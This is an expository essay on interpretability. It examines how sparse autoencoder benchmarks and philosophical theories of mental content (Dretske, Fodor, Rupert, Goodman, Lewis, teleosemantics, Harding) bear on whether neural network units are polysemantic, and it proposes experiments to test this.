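Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, turned ambiguous words into a benchmark for SAEs. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same sense and half with different senses. For each pair, they check whether the latent that fires most strongly for the word is the same in both sentences. An ideal SAE would have the same strongest latent for every same-sense pair and for no different-sense pair. Published SAEs for three models came nowhere near this:

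| SAE trained on | Same latent, same sense | Same latent, different senses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so the strongest latents of the last two SAEs carry almost no information about the sense. Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2. In layer 4, accuracy rose from 60 percent with eight latents per dimension to 67 percent with 64, then levelled off. SAEs with a plain ReLU had an F1 of 0.76. Newer types designed to reconstruct activations from fewer latents scored between 0.62 and 0.67, no better than always answering "same", which would score 0.67. In one of these newer types, the strongest latent was the same in more than 99 percent of pairs, regardless of the sense.

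That is what one would expect if the strongest latent stood for the word. A weaker latent could still distinguish lenders from riversides, and the benchmark would miss it. Each of the two latents would then have one meaning, although the SAE would fail. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may not reflect the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the active latents instead. The findings about blended latents support this, since most of the latents active for an ambiguous word were not sense-blind. (The SAEs they trained themselves were also hardly sparse. A standard one used 531 latents on a typical input to describe a list of 768 numbers.)

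The benchmark also depends on how finely its labels divide senses. "Space" has the same label in an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth, while "save" has different labels in saving time and saving old photographs. The same SAE would score differently if the labels came from a dictionary that divided these senses differently.

### Homonymous, polysemous or general

Linguists would call a unit that responds to both cats and cars homonymous, because its meanings are unrelated. The forum essay *polysemanticity is a misnomer* argues that most units which researchers call polysemantic are general, rather than homonymous or polysemous. Its example is the English word "gate", which has one broad meaning. A speaker of a language with separate words for gates for people and gates for cars might think it has two.

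The essay examines neurons in GPT-2 XL and finds mostly abstract themes, such as the closing remarks of a sales email or fears about new technology like 5G. The hardest case was a neuron that fires for recipes and erotic stories, though the essay suggests that even these share a theme of pleasure. It proposes thinking of neurons as a palette of primary ideas, which a model mixes to represent more specific ones. For example, "Golden Gate Bridge" might combine a suspension bridge, San Francisco and the colour orange.

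The point about "gate" is sound, since a researcher who lists the kinds of input that activate a unit can easily mistake those kinds for different meanings. The palette is also plausible, and fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that it usually takes several atoms to match one elementary human meaning. But it is a claim about how units combine, and a palette could include units with several unrelated meanings. The argument about pleasure is weaker, because someone who looks hard enough can find a theme for almost any two things. If the neuron stood for pleasure, it should also fire for hot baths and good music, but the essay doesn't report whether it does.

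Some units may fit none of the three categories. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents with opposite directions that seemed to track whatever the current topic was. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers strengthened one latent in a pair, the model's writing often moved towards the matching topic. A language model judge could nearly always identify which latent the writing matched when given examples from the same text, but was unsure in 53 to 80 percent of cases when the examples came from other texts. Such a latent resembles the word "it", which refers to different things in different conversations without having a separate sense for each.

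### Turning tests for word senses into experiments

Linguists' tests for word senses could help sort units into these categories. This report proposes the following way to adapt them, which is not an established method.

Quine's test looks for something of which a word is both true and false. The counterpart for a unit is an input that fits one proposed meaning but not another. For a unit that fires for both kinds of "bank", the most useful inputs leave the word out:

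| Input | If the unit means the word | If it means lenders | If it packs in both senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" (lender) | fires | fires | fires |
| "bank" (riverside) | fires | silent | fires |
| "lender" | silent | fires | fires |
| "shore" | silent | silent | fires |

Ait Hou and Hwa count sense-blind latents using only the first two rows, which cannot distinguish the first column from the last. The clue to the sense should come before the word so that a model that reads left to right can use it.

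Aristotle's definitional test requires a single definition that covers everything the word applies to and nothing else. A researcher could write the narrowest description that covers a unit's known inputs, then test it on new inputs that fit the description but resemble none of the old ones. For the neuron that fires for recipes and erotica, the description would be "pleasure" and the new inputs would be the hot baths and the music. If the neuron doesn't fire for them, "pleasure" is too broad, and the neuron has either two meanings or a narrower one that nobody has thought of. Recipes and erotica might share only words such as "cream", which the essay also mentions.

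In the "so did" test, a word has to keep its sense from one clause to the next. Swapping activations between two sentences is a similar test, and Scott and colleagues provide a model for it, but their experiment needs another control. Swapping the activations for "cousin" between a sentence about a man and one about a woman might change the next word from "he" to "she", although "cousin" has only one sense. The control should swap activations between sentences that use the word in the same sense but differ just as much in other ways. The swap would suggest ambiguity only if it had a larger effect when the senses differ. The test is of little use for a single neuron, whose activation is one number. If a neuron fires equally strongly for cats and cars, swapping the two values changes nothing, however many meanings the neuron has.

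The pun "Mary and her visa expired on the same day" uses "expired" in two senses at once. A similar experiment on a unit would present both of its supposed meanings together, such as a cat sitting on a car. Superposition works best when features rarely appear together, so if the unit combines two unrelated features, the network should make more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures of two things that don't share a unit. A unit with one general meaning that covers both should cause no extra mistakes. As with words, finding no extra mistakes would prove little, because other neurons may distinguish the two features.

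None of these experiments distinguishes homonymy, where two meanings are unrelated, from polysemy, where they are related. For words, one clue is whether other languages also use a single word for both meanings. A similar test for networks would be to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. If cats and cars share a neuron only by accident, the next network should pair cats with something else. If recipes and erotica share a neuron every time, they are probably related in some way that affects what the network learns, though the relation could be as shallow as a shared vocabulary.

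## Meaning as carried information

Words have meanings because people use them to communicate. Nobody communicates with neuron 55, so if it means *cat face*, something else must explain why. Philosophers have the same problem with thoughts. A thought about a cat presumably depends on some state of the brain, and philosophers want to explain what gives that state its content without assuming that something else already has content.

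Many of their theories start from causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes. Dennis Stampe, who helped start this line of work in 1977, considered a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, but it is of Judy because she played the right causal role in producing it. A few years later, Fred Dretske based a theory on information, which is close to what interpretability researchers study when they look at the inputs that activate a unit.

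### Dretske's definition

Dretske published the theory in a 1981 book, and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates its central definition. A signal *r* carries the information that something is F if

P(F | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(F | *k*) < 1

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The connection also has to be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm.

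Dretske had three reasons for requiring certainty. If a probability of 90 percent were enough, a signal could carry "it is a cat" and "it is black", each 91 percent likely, without carrying "it is a black cat", which might be only 82 percent likely. Information could also be lost in copying, since two links that are each 91 percent reliable can form a chain that is only 83 percent reliable. Finally, someone who draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that the ball is red before looking.

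One objection is that nothing in the real world is certain. Dretske replied that some conditions count as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could break, but if every such possibility counted, no instrument would carry any information. He accepted that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary. In an ordinary trained network, the input determines the activation, so the uncertainty comes from which inputs one considers. Holding conditions fixed then means leaving some inputs out.

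A signal that carries the information "it is a square" also carries "it is a rectangle", "it is not a circle" and "it is a circle or a square". To give the signal a single content, Dretske chose the most specific piece of information it carries, which includes all the others.

### The cat-or-car argument

Imagine a tidier version of neuron 55. On a large set of pictures, 60 percent of its firings are on cat faces and 40 percent are on the fronts of cars. It never fires on anything else, and no picture contains both. Dretske's definition then leads to an odd conclusion:

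1. A unit's content is the most specific information that its firing carries.
2. Its firing carries the information that something is F if and only if F is certain given the firing and was not certain before.
3. Given that this unit fires, the probability of a cat face is 0.6 and the probability of a car front is 0.4.
4. So its firing carries neither "cat" nor "car" (from 2 and 3).
5. Given that it fires, "cat or car" is certain, and no more specific description is.
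6. So the unit has one content, "cat or car" (from 1, 2 and 5).
7. The same reasoning applies to any unit, because a list of the form "A or B or C" can cover whatever activates it.
8. So every unit that carries information has exactly one content, and no unit is polysemantic.

The conclusion holds for any example. If a unit's firing makes F certain and makes G certain, it also makes "F and G" certain. Everything the unit carries therefore combines into one most specific piece of information. Dretske set the probability at 1 to get this result, which means that no unit can have two contents.

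If we accepted the conclusion that the unit has one meaning, the neuron that fires for both academic citations and Korean text would have one meaning too, and "monosemantic" would no longer distinguish units from one another. The definition also gives the wrong result for units that seem to have one meaning. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent sometimes fires on other text, so its firing does not carry the information that the text is in Arabic script, only that it is either in Arabic script or one of the other kinds of text the latent fires on.

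### Doing without certainty

The philosopher Patrick Suppes called the demand for certainty a mistake in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), agrees, because hardly any signal that animals rely on would meet it. A vervet monkey's eagle alarm makes an eagle more likely, not certain. On Scarantino's account, a signal carries information about a state if it changes that state's probability, by an amount

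log₂ [P(state | signal, background) / P(state | background)]

Suppose that 1 percent of all pictures show a cat face and another 1 percent show a car front. For the cat-and-car unit this gives:

| | Before | Given a firing | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1% | 60% | +5.9 |
| Car front | 1% | 40% | +5.3 |
| Cat face or car front | 2% | 100% | +5.6 |

The unit now carries information about cats and, separately, about cars, which looks like progress. For Scarantino, a signal's full content is the new probability of every possible state and how much each probability changed. One could count meanings by counting the states that become more likely.

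That count depends on how one lists the states. InceptionV1's dog-head neuron raises the probability of two states if the list separates left-facing heads from right-facing ones, and of one state if it doesn't. Choosing the state whose probability changes most is no better, because this selects "cat" over "cat or car" but also "tabby" over "cat" if the unit fires most readily for tabbies. Brian Skyrms, who proposed a related account, also derives a statement from each signal by joining with "or" all the states the signal does not rule out, which for this unit again gives "cat or car".

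### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor raised the general difficulty, called the *disjunction problem*, as an objection to Dretske and Stampe in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). Suppose a mental symbol is usually caused by one kind of thing and sometimes by another. The symbol then correlates better with "one or the other" than with either alone. If correlation determines content, the symbol means the disjunction, and its occurrences are never mistakes.

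Fodor wanted to explain error, so he was choosing between two descriptions. For the cat-and-car unit, either it means *cat* and is wrong 40 percent of the time, or it means *cat or car* and is always right. Interpretability researchers add a third description, that the unit has two meanings. All three descriptions fit the same firings, so a researcher who calls the car pictures false alarms has already decided that the unit means *cat*.

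Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the problem against the hypothesis that large models converge on a shared representation of reality. The evidence for this hypothesis is that inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in others. Landau and Keren object that such correlations can't explain why a state represents one thing and not another, or how that state could misrepresent something.

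Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but none is generally accepted. Most were designed to separate the first description from the second. It is less clear whether any can also separate the second from the third.

### Learning periods and ideal conditions

Dretske used a state's development to explain how it can be wrong. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects the child until a state in the child's head responds consistently to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state still means *bird*, because it developed to carry information about birds.

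For a network, one would calculate the probabilities from the training data alone and treat later firings on other things as errors. Fodor objected that no moment separates learning a symbol from using it, but this objection is weaker for networks because developers stop adjusting the weights at a definite time. His main objection still applies. If the aeroplane had appeared just before the end of the lessons, the child would have said "bird" then too, so the child had learned to respond to "bird or aeroplane". Researchers can check this by loading the weights saved shortly before training ended and showing the network the new picture. Those weights will barely differ from the final ones, so the unit will almost always fire.

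Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child. But then the content depends on what the teacher intended, and the content of that intention also needs explaining. A theory on which training gives units functions would need a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on a teacher. The learning period doesn't help with neuron 55 either, because InceptionV1's training pictures included plenty of cats and cars, so the neuron's content was already "cat or car" during training.

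Another reply is that only firings under ideal or normal conditions count. A fox seen through fog may make someone think of a dog, but in good light it would not, so the thought means *dog*. A similar test for a vision model would compare clear, well-lit pictures with blurred or partly hidden ones. If the unit's car firings disappeared in the clear pictures, that would be decent evidence that they were mistakes. If they remained, the unit's content would again be "cat or car". Neuron 55's car firings would probably remain, since recognisable car fronts activate it.

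The choice of conditions can also determine what a unit appears to mean. Fodor gives the example of a coin in his pocket. Its diameter depends on both his body temperature and the air temperature. If one stays fixed, the diameter tracks the other, and nothing about the coin determines which is the content and which is a background condition. Similarly, a researcher who tested the cat-and-car unit only on indoor pictures might conclude that it means *cat*, and one who used only street scenes might conclude that it means *car*. Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT neuron is a real example of this problem, since it seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset. Fodor thought that people can identify the normal conditions for a thermometer or a voltmeter only because they know what it is for.

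### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, from 1987, relies on how some connections depend on others. Foxes make people think of dogs only because foxes look like dogs and dogs make people think of dogs. If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too. But if someone learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still make that person think of dogs. The fox connection depends on the dog connection and not the reverse, so the thought means *dog*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the dependence must hold at a given moment, not through the history of learning. Otherwise, the saliva of a dog that has learned to salivate at a bell would mean *food*.

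This theory handles some units well. A language model's latent for dogs might also fire on the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" That isn't a mistake, but it seems wrong to include the question in the latent's meaning. If the latent fires on the question only because the model associates Fido with dogs, its content is still *dog*.

To test the cat-and-car unit, a researcher would find the earlier units through which cat faces activate it, remove their contribution and see whether cars still do. The same experiment in reverse would remove the route for cars. There are four possible results:

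| Cars still activate it without the cat route | Cats still activate it without the car route | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | means *cat*; cars are mistakes |
| yes | no | means *car*; cats are mistakes |
| yes | yes | the connections are independent |
| no | no | the connections depend on each other |

A neuron that combines two unrelated features should give the third result. In *Covariance II*, the philosopher Robert Cummins explains that, on Fodor's theory, a symbol means "A or B" when its two connections are on a par in this way. The theory therefore treats the neuron as having one disjunctive content, although researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

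If we kept the experiment but dropped Fodor's interpretation and counted independent connections as separate meanings, the dog-head neuron would probably have two meanings, because left-facing and right-facing heads activate it by separate pathways. Asymmetric dependence is useful because it can separate a mistake from a meaning, but it doesn't show whether a feature has two meanings or one broad one.

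The fourth result is also hard to interpret. The encyclopedia's example is jade, a name for two minerals that people once could not tell apart. Anything that stopped one mineral from causing the thought *jade* would have stopped the other too, so neither mineral's connection to the thought was more basic. This makes it hard to assign the thought any content under the theory, even though a single broad content, *jade*, seems right.

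A further objection from Cummins would affect the experiment itself. Suppose cats and cars both activate a detector for shiny round things, which in turn activates the unit. Cutting the connection from the detector to the unit stops both cats and cars from activating the unit. Changing an earlier layer so that cars no longer activate the detector stops only cars, and the corresponding change for cats stops only cats. The asymmetry appears only if the researcher makes the first kind of change for cats and the second kind for cars. If the researcher makes the same kind of change for both, the cat and car connections either depend on each other or are independent. Fodor could specify which change to make in each case, but Cummins doubts that such a carefully adjusted condition would explain why the unit means *cat*.

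Images cause a different problem. A vision model receives only pixels, so cats activate a unit only through certain pixel patterns. The generated images that activate neuron 55 contain those patterns, though no cat was involved in making them. If someone changed how cats look, cats would stop activating the unit, but the patterns would still activate it. The unit's connection with cats therefore depends on its connection with pixel patterns, and by Fodor's rule the unit might mean a pixel pattern rather than a cat.

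### The best test

Robert Rupert's *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (1999) proposes that a symbol refers to the natural kind with the highest *success rate* for that symbol. A kind's success rate is the share of the occasions when its members cause any symbol on which they cause this one. Perhaps only 5 percent of Rupert's own thoughts of *horse* come from seeing horses, and the rest from conversation and other thoughts. But when a horse does make him think of something, he nearly always thinks *horse*, so the success rate of horses for that symbol may be above 99 percent.

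In the terms used for neural networks, Rupert replaces precision with sensitivity. This can change which meaning a unit is given. Suppose the test set has 1,000 cat faces and 500 car fronts, and the unit fires on 600 of the cats and 400 of the cars. Cats account for 60 percent of the firings, so precision is higher for cats. But the unit fires on 60 percent of the cats and 80 percent of the cars, so sensitivity is higher for cars. The unit would therefore mean "car", except that Rupert's theory covers only natural kinds, such as animals and chemical substances, and cars are probably not a natural kind.

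Whichever wins, the unit gets at most one content, because the comparison was meant to find the one thing a symbol refers to. It can't show that a symbol refers to two things. A researcher could instead report both success rates and count every kind whose rate is above some threshold, but would again need a list of kinds that excludes "cat or car".

### Can a ban on disjunctions be principled?

The simplest way to block the argument is to rule that "cat or car" is not a possible content. The unit would then need two contents, *cat* and *car*, to account for all its firings. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds has this effect, although Adams and Aizawa (2017), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, doubt that he needs it to solve the disjunction problem. Any such ban needs a way to identify disjunctions, and checking for the word "or" is not a reliable one.

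Nelson Goodman showed why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" as applying to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, but people expect emeralds examined later to be green. "Grue" looks like an artificial combination only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Someone who starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" has to define green as "grue if examined before that time, and bleen otherwise". The same argument applies to the neuron. If a language has the basic words "furry" and "carcat", which means anything that is a cat face or a car front, then "cat face" needs a compound definition, "furry carcat".

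Goodman answered that "green" has a long record of use in successful predictions and "grue" doesn't. That record reflects what people have said and done, so a ban based on it would allow only contents that suit human habits.

David Lewis offered a more objective answer in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties are *natural*, meaning that things that share them are alike regardless of what anyone thinks. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Others are less natural, but still natural to some degree if one can define them fairly simply from these. When two interpretations fit the evidence equally well, the one with more natural contents is better. By this standard, "cat" should be a better interpretation than "cat or car", because defining "cat or car" requires defining both an animal and a machine.

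The usual objection is that people judge naturalness by their own standards. Nobody can define "cat" in terms of mass and charge, much less base64 or an academic citation, and compare the lengths of the definitions. In practice, someone decides that cats seem to belong together and that cats and cars don't. Lewis could still be right that there are natural properties, but the objection shows that his theory can't settle disputed cases for interpretability researchers. The theory may also exclude good candidates such as Arabic script and web requests, which are human inventions and unlikely to be especially natural in his sense.

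A better standard for this purpose might be what is natural for the network. Goodman's puzzle was about which properties support predictions from old cases to new ones, and researchers could test that. They could train a new classifier on a whole layer's activations, using an arbitrary label for some left-facing dog heads and unrelated pictures as the contrast, and then check whether it gives right-facing dog heads the same label. They could do the same with cats and cars. If the classifier extends the label from one kind of dog head to the other but not from cats to cars, the network treats the first pair as one category and the second as two. This is a suggestion rather than an established test. A classifier might also extend a label from cats to dogs, only less strongly, so researchers would still have to decide how strong the effect must be for two groups to count as a single category.

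### Tests that rest on this picture

Precision is the conditional probability in Dretske's definition, with a threshold below 1. Scores based on human labels therefore depend most directly on his account, as do tests of whether a written description predicts when the feature fires. Both methods can distinguish one meaning from two only because they exclude some disjunctions. The list of labels leaves out "cat or car", or a judge rejects a description that names two unrelated things.

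Fereidouni and colleagues' score is an even clearer case. When the concepts are equally common, the numerator of their formula is *mutual information*, the average of Scarantino's log ratios over all concepts and activations. It measures how much information a unit's activation carries about which concept is present. This is why a unit that responds to unrelated topics at different strengths could get a perfect score.

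Similarity-based scores also use the inputs that are likely when a unit fires. They don't need a list of labels, but they rule out "cat or car" as a single meaning because an encoder places cats and cars far apart. In the odd-one-out test, a person or a language model makes that judgment instead.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the view behind such measures as the least restrictive of three ways to think about representation. On this view, a state represents anything it carries information about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture at once. The view also has no account of error. If someone puts on glasses that swap left and right and then reaches the wrong way, the state of their visual system carries as much information about where things are as it did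 before.

The geometric tests for separate directions and interventions on a unit's effects do not depend on this view. The geometric tests compare directions, not the inputs associated with them, and the interventions can show whether the network uses the information the unit carries.

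## Meaning as a function acquired in training

*Teleosemantic* theories explain a state's meaning in terms of functions. On these theories, a state means what it has the function of indicating, or what has to be present if the systems that use the state are to do their job. It is wrong if it occurs when that thing is absent. Such errors are hard to explain if a state's meaning is just the information it carries, but a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A diseased pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we say that it is malfunctioning.

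Most of these theories derive functions from a history of selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function and the sound is a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the selection can't depend on anyone's intentions, because intentions have content too, and the theory would then explain one state's content by another's.

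Dretske moved to a theory of this kind in the 1980s, and found a problem with it in some ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can pull them up to their deaths. The magnets give a false indication in this case if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but a correct one if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Nothing in the bacteria's history obviously favours one description over the other.

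### What the frog's signal means

The usual example is a frog, which snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. Some state of its visual system sets off the snap, and philosophers disagree about whether that state means *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*.

Ruth Millikan explains a signal's meaning by looking at whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if many slaps are false alarms. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same analysis to monkey calls, whose meaning depends on the behaviour of the monkeys that respond. In the frog, the signal's consumer is the system for catching prey. That system fed earlier frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan takes the signal to mean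 *frog food*.

Karen Neander's view, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes it, is that a state means what it has the function of responding to. Toads evolved a state that responds to small, dark, moving objects because toads with this state caught more flies. The state therefore has the function of responding to such objects, so it means *small, dark and moving*.

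Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory is closer to Millikan's on this point but allows more sources of function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists three: natural selection, contribution to an individual's own survival, and learning from feedback. For Shea, a behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of outcome that made it stable in the past. Frogs kept snapping at small dark things because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious, not because they were small and dark.

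The candidates give different verdicts on unusual objects:

| Moving object | *Small dark moving thing* | *Food* | *Fly* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | right | right | right |
| Edible black beetle | right | right | wrong |
| Lead pellet | right | wrong | wrong |

Each theory has a drawback. Neander's implies that a frog that fills its stomach with pellets has made no perceptual mistake. Millikan's may put too much into the content, since the snap would also have done the frog no good if the fly were infected or a crow were standing nearby. Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets them see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state that responds to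 red means that there are no snorf around, although a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts that the state has this meaning.

Fodor doubted that selection could determine exactly what something has the function of detecting. As Cappelen and Dever (2021) summarise his objection in *Making AI Intelligible*, if all and only flies are small dark flying things, a function of detecting flies seems biologically identical to a function of detecting small dark flying things.

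Cappelen and Dever describe a similar problem for a network that recognises stop signs. We can tell from training only that the network responds to some property, which they call S, that most of the stop-sign photographs have and most of the others lack. S may be a relation among pixels too complicated for anyone to grasp. A few bits of coloured tape on a stop sign can make such a network miss it. This is a mistake if the network's output means *stop sign*, but not if it means *S*, because the taped sign lacks S.

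### Several descriptions of one success

The frog's signal is not polysemantic, even though it has three candidate meanings: fly, food, and small dark moving thing. Every fly that fed a frog was all three, so the candidates describe the same successes in different ways. Neuron 55 is polysemantic because its firings fall into separate groups, some for cat faces and others for the fronts of cars.

The two problems also require different evidence. A researcher can notice that neuron 55 responds to both cats and cars just by looking at ordinary pictures, but needs something like the pellet to choose between *fly* and *small dark moving thing*, because the pellet separates properties that went together throughout the frog's history.

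A unit's meaning can be unclear, and the same unit may also have more than one meaning. Even if researchers established whether neuron 55 responds to cat faces or only to a certain arrangement of eyes and whiskers, they would still need to determine whether it has two meanings.

### Is gradient descent selection?

To apply these theories to a network, we need to know where its units get their functions. Cappelen and Dever suggest three possible sources of an AI system's purpose, without choosing one: its designers' intentions, whatever promotes its survival, or the combined goals of humans and the system. Designers' intentions are little help with single units, since presumably nobody at Google intended neuron 55 to respond to anything in particular. Training is a more plausible source of a unit's function.

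Suppose a unit's activation is f = ReLU(**w** · **x** + b), where **x** is the list of activations from the previous layer, **w** is the unit's weights and b is a bias. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights by

Δ**w** = −η Σ g **x**

The sum runs over the training examples on which the unit fires. The learning rate η is a small positive number, and g is the rate at which the loss would rise if the unit fired more strongly on a given example. If stronger firing would lower the loss, g is negative, so the weights move towards **x** and the unit fires more strongly on similar inputs. If it would raise the loss, the weights move away from **x**.

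Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection to produce functions. Training keeps weights that reduce error, much as evolution keeps traits that increase fitness. Mutations are random, unlike changes to weights, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, since both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right. If anything, the link between effect and change is tighter in training, because each weight is adjusted according to its estimated effect on the loss, whereas in evolution a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

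Some philosophers count differential retention as selection, even without copying. Justin Garson defends this view so that processes inside a single brain can create functions. This position offers a possible reply to the objection that selection needs competing variants, whereas gradient descent modifies a single network.

An effect can explain why something persists without being its function. Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. But if a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, this definition implies that the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Wright later required the effect to be beneficial. A similar problem arises in networks. A neuron that never fires adds nothing to the sum above, so gradient descent doesn't change its weights and it stays silent. Its silence explains why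 its weights survive but isn't its function, so we should also require that the effect lowered the loss.

A more serious objection concerns the first stage of training, in which language models learn to predict the next token. Williams argues that this stage stabilises only statistically probable continuations, because it would not penalise a continuation that was probable but false. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name capitals, but right if its task is to continue text the way people do. Later training on human ratings is different, because the raters judge answers partly by what they mean. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise finds it hard to locate functions directed at the world in next-word prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that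 a model may predict text by representing the world. They point to a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent, and editing those activations changed the model's moves accordingly.

The Othello result is good evidence that training a model to predict text-like sequences can produce units that track something beyond the sequence. It doesn't show whether a unit means a black disc or a pattern of moves, the same ambiguity as in the frog example. This dispute affects what units mean more than how many meanings they have.

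*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a broader objection to Dretske's claim that a learning period turns an information-carrying state into a representation. Wu argues that this presupposes a system already organised to use the state in the right way. But a neural network starts training with random weights, so its later layers initially make no sensible use of any unit, and the units and the layers that use them develop together. This may answer Wu's objection for simple detectors, but Wu is interested in a richer kind of representation, where the system itself is organised to treat its errors as errors, and gradient descent doesn't guarantee that.

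SAE latents need separate treatment because they are trained separately from the original network. This training gives them the function of helping to reconstruct the network's activations. If a latent responds to cats, the function of detecting cats could belong only to the direction in the network that the latent picks out, and only if the network's training shaped that direction to detect cats.

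### Swampman and a network without a past

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, talks and acts just like Davidson but has no history of evolution or learning. His states therefore have no selected functions and, on a strict teleosemantic theory, no content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to scientific accounts of the mind, in which the Swampman case was the most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

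Swampman's counterpart is a network whose randomly generated weights happen to match those of a trained network. (With only 1,000 weights and 256 possible values for each, the odds are about 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁸.) Every test of similarity, geometry or causal role would give the same results for both networks, but under a strict teleosemantic theory, the random network's units would have no meanings. An ordinary copy of the trained network is different. Its weights have their values because training shaped the original, so it inherits the original's functions much as an animal inherits its heart.

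According to Landau and Keren, Shea answers that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires some as he learns from feedback. The random network could likewise acquire functions through further training. Shea also allows that functions can come from design. In the small network for comparing shapes that Geiger and colleagues describe, somebody chose the weights for a purpose instead of training them, so its neurons can have functions too.

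This answer is consistent, but it awkwardly makes interpretability depend on a network's training history. Someone who wants to predict what a network will do next needs to know its weights, not how training produced them. Training history is more useful for deciding which of a unit's firings are mistakes.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas shared by several philosophical theories, including Shea's, into experiments on networks. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a noun is singular, if it meets three conditions:

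| Condition | Experiment | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| **Information:** the activations carry information about the property | Train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations | The probe succeeds on new inputs |
| **Use:** the network uses that information for its task | Remove the information and leave the rest unchanged | The output gets worse |
| **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property | Find a case where they are wrong and correct them | The output improves |

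A successful probe sets a lower limit on the information that the activations h carry about a property Z. This mutual information is H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H is entropy. The probe's expected cross-entropy loss is at least H(Z | h), so the information is at least H(Z) minus that loss. For a property that is present half the time, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

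Testing for use is harder, because the same activations can carry information about several properties. In the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us", the verb should be "waves", not "wave". If a researcher removes the information about the subject's number and the model no longer gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", the model seems to have used that information. But the intervention might also have scrambled information about the sentence's grammatical structure. Harding therefore requires that probes for all other properties give nearly the same predictions after the intervention as before it.

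She also requires that every plausible probe for the property become less certain. A probe is plausible if it could stand in for how the later layers read the information, so it should be linear if they are. Baker and colleagues note that the signals leaving the eye contain information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily read that information out, which is a good reason to limit the probes this way. Harding does not specify exactly which probes are plausible, and no experiment can check all of them, or all other properties, so real tests only approximate the conditions.

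Her example of misrepresentation is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations only so that the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

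*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding makes claims about representation less general by tying representation to a particular task. It also says misrepresentation need not be a condition. Harding includes it because researchers often want to explain a model's failures. That seems a good enough reason to test for misrepresentation, even if a state could represent something without ever being wrong.

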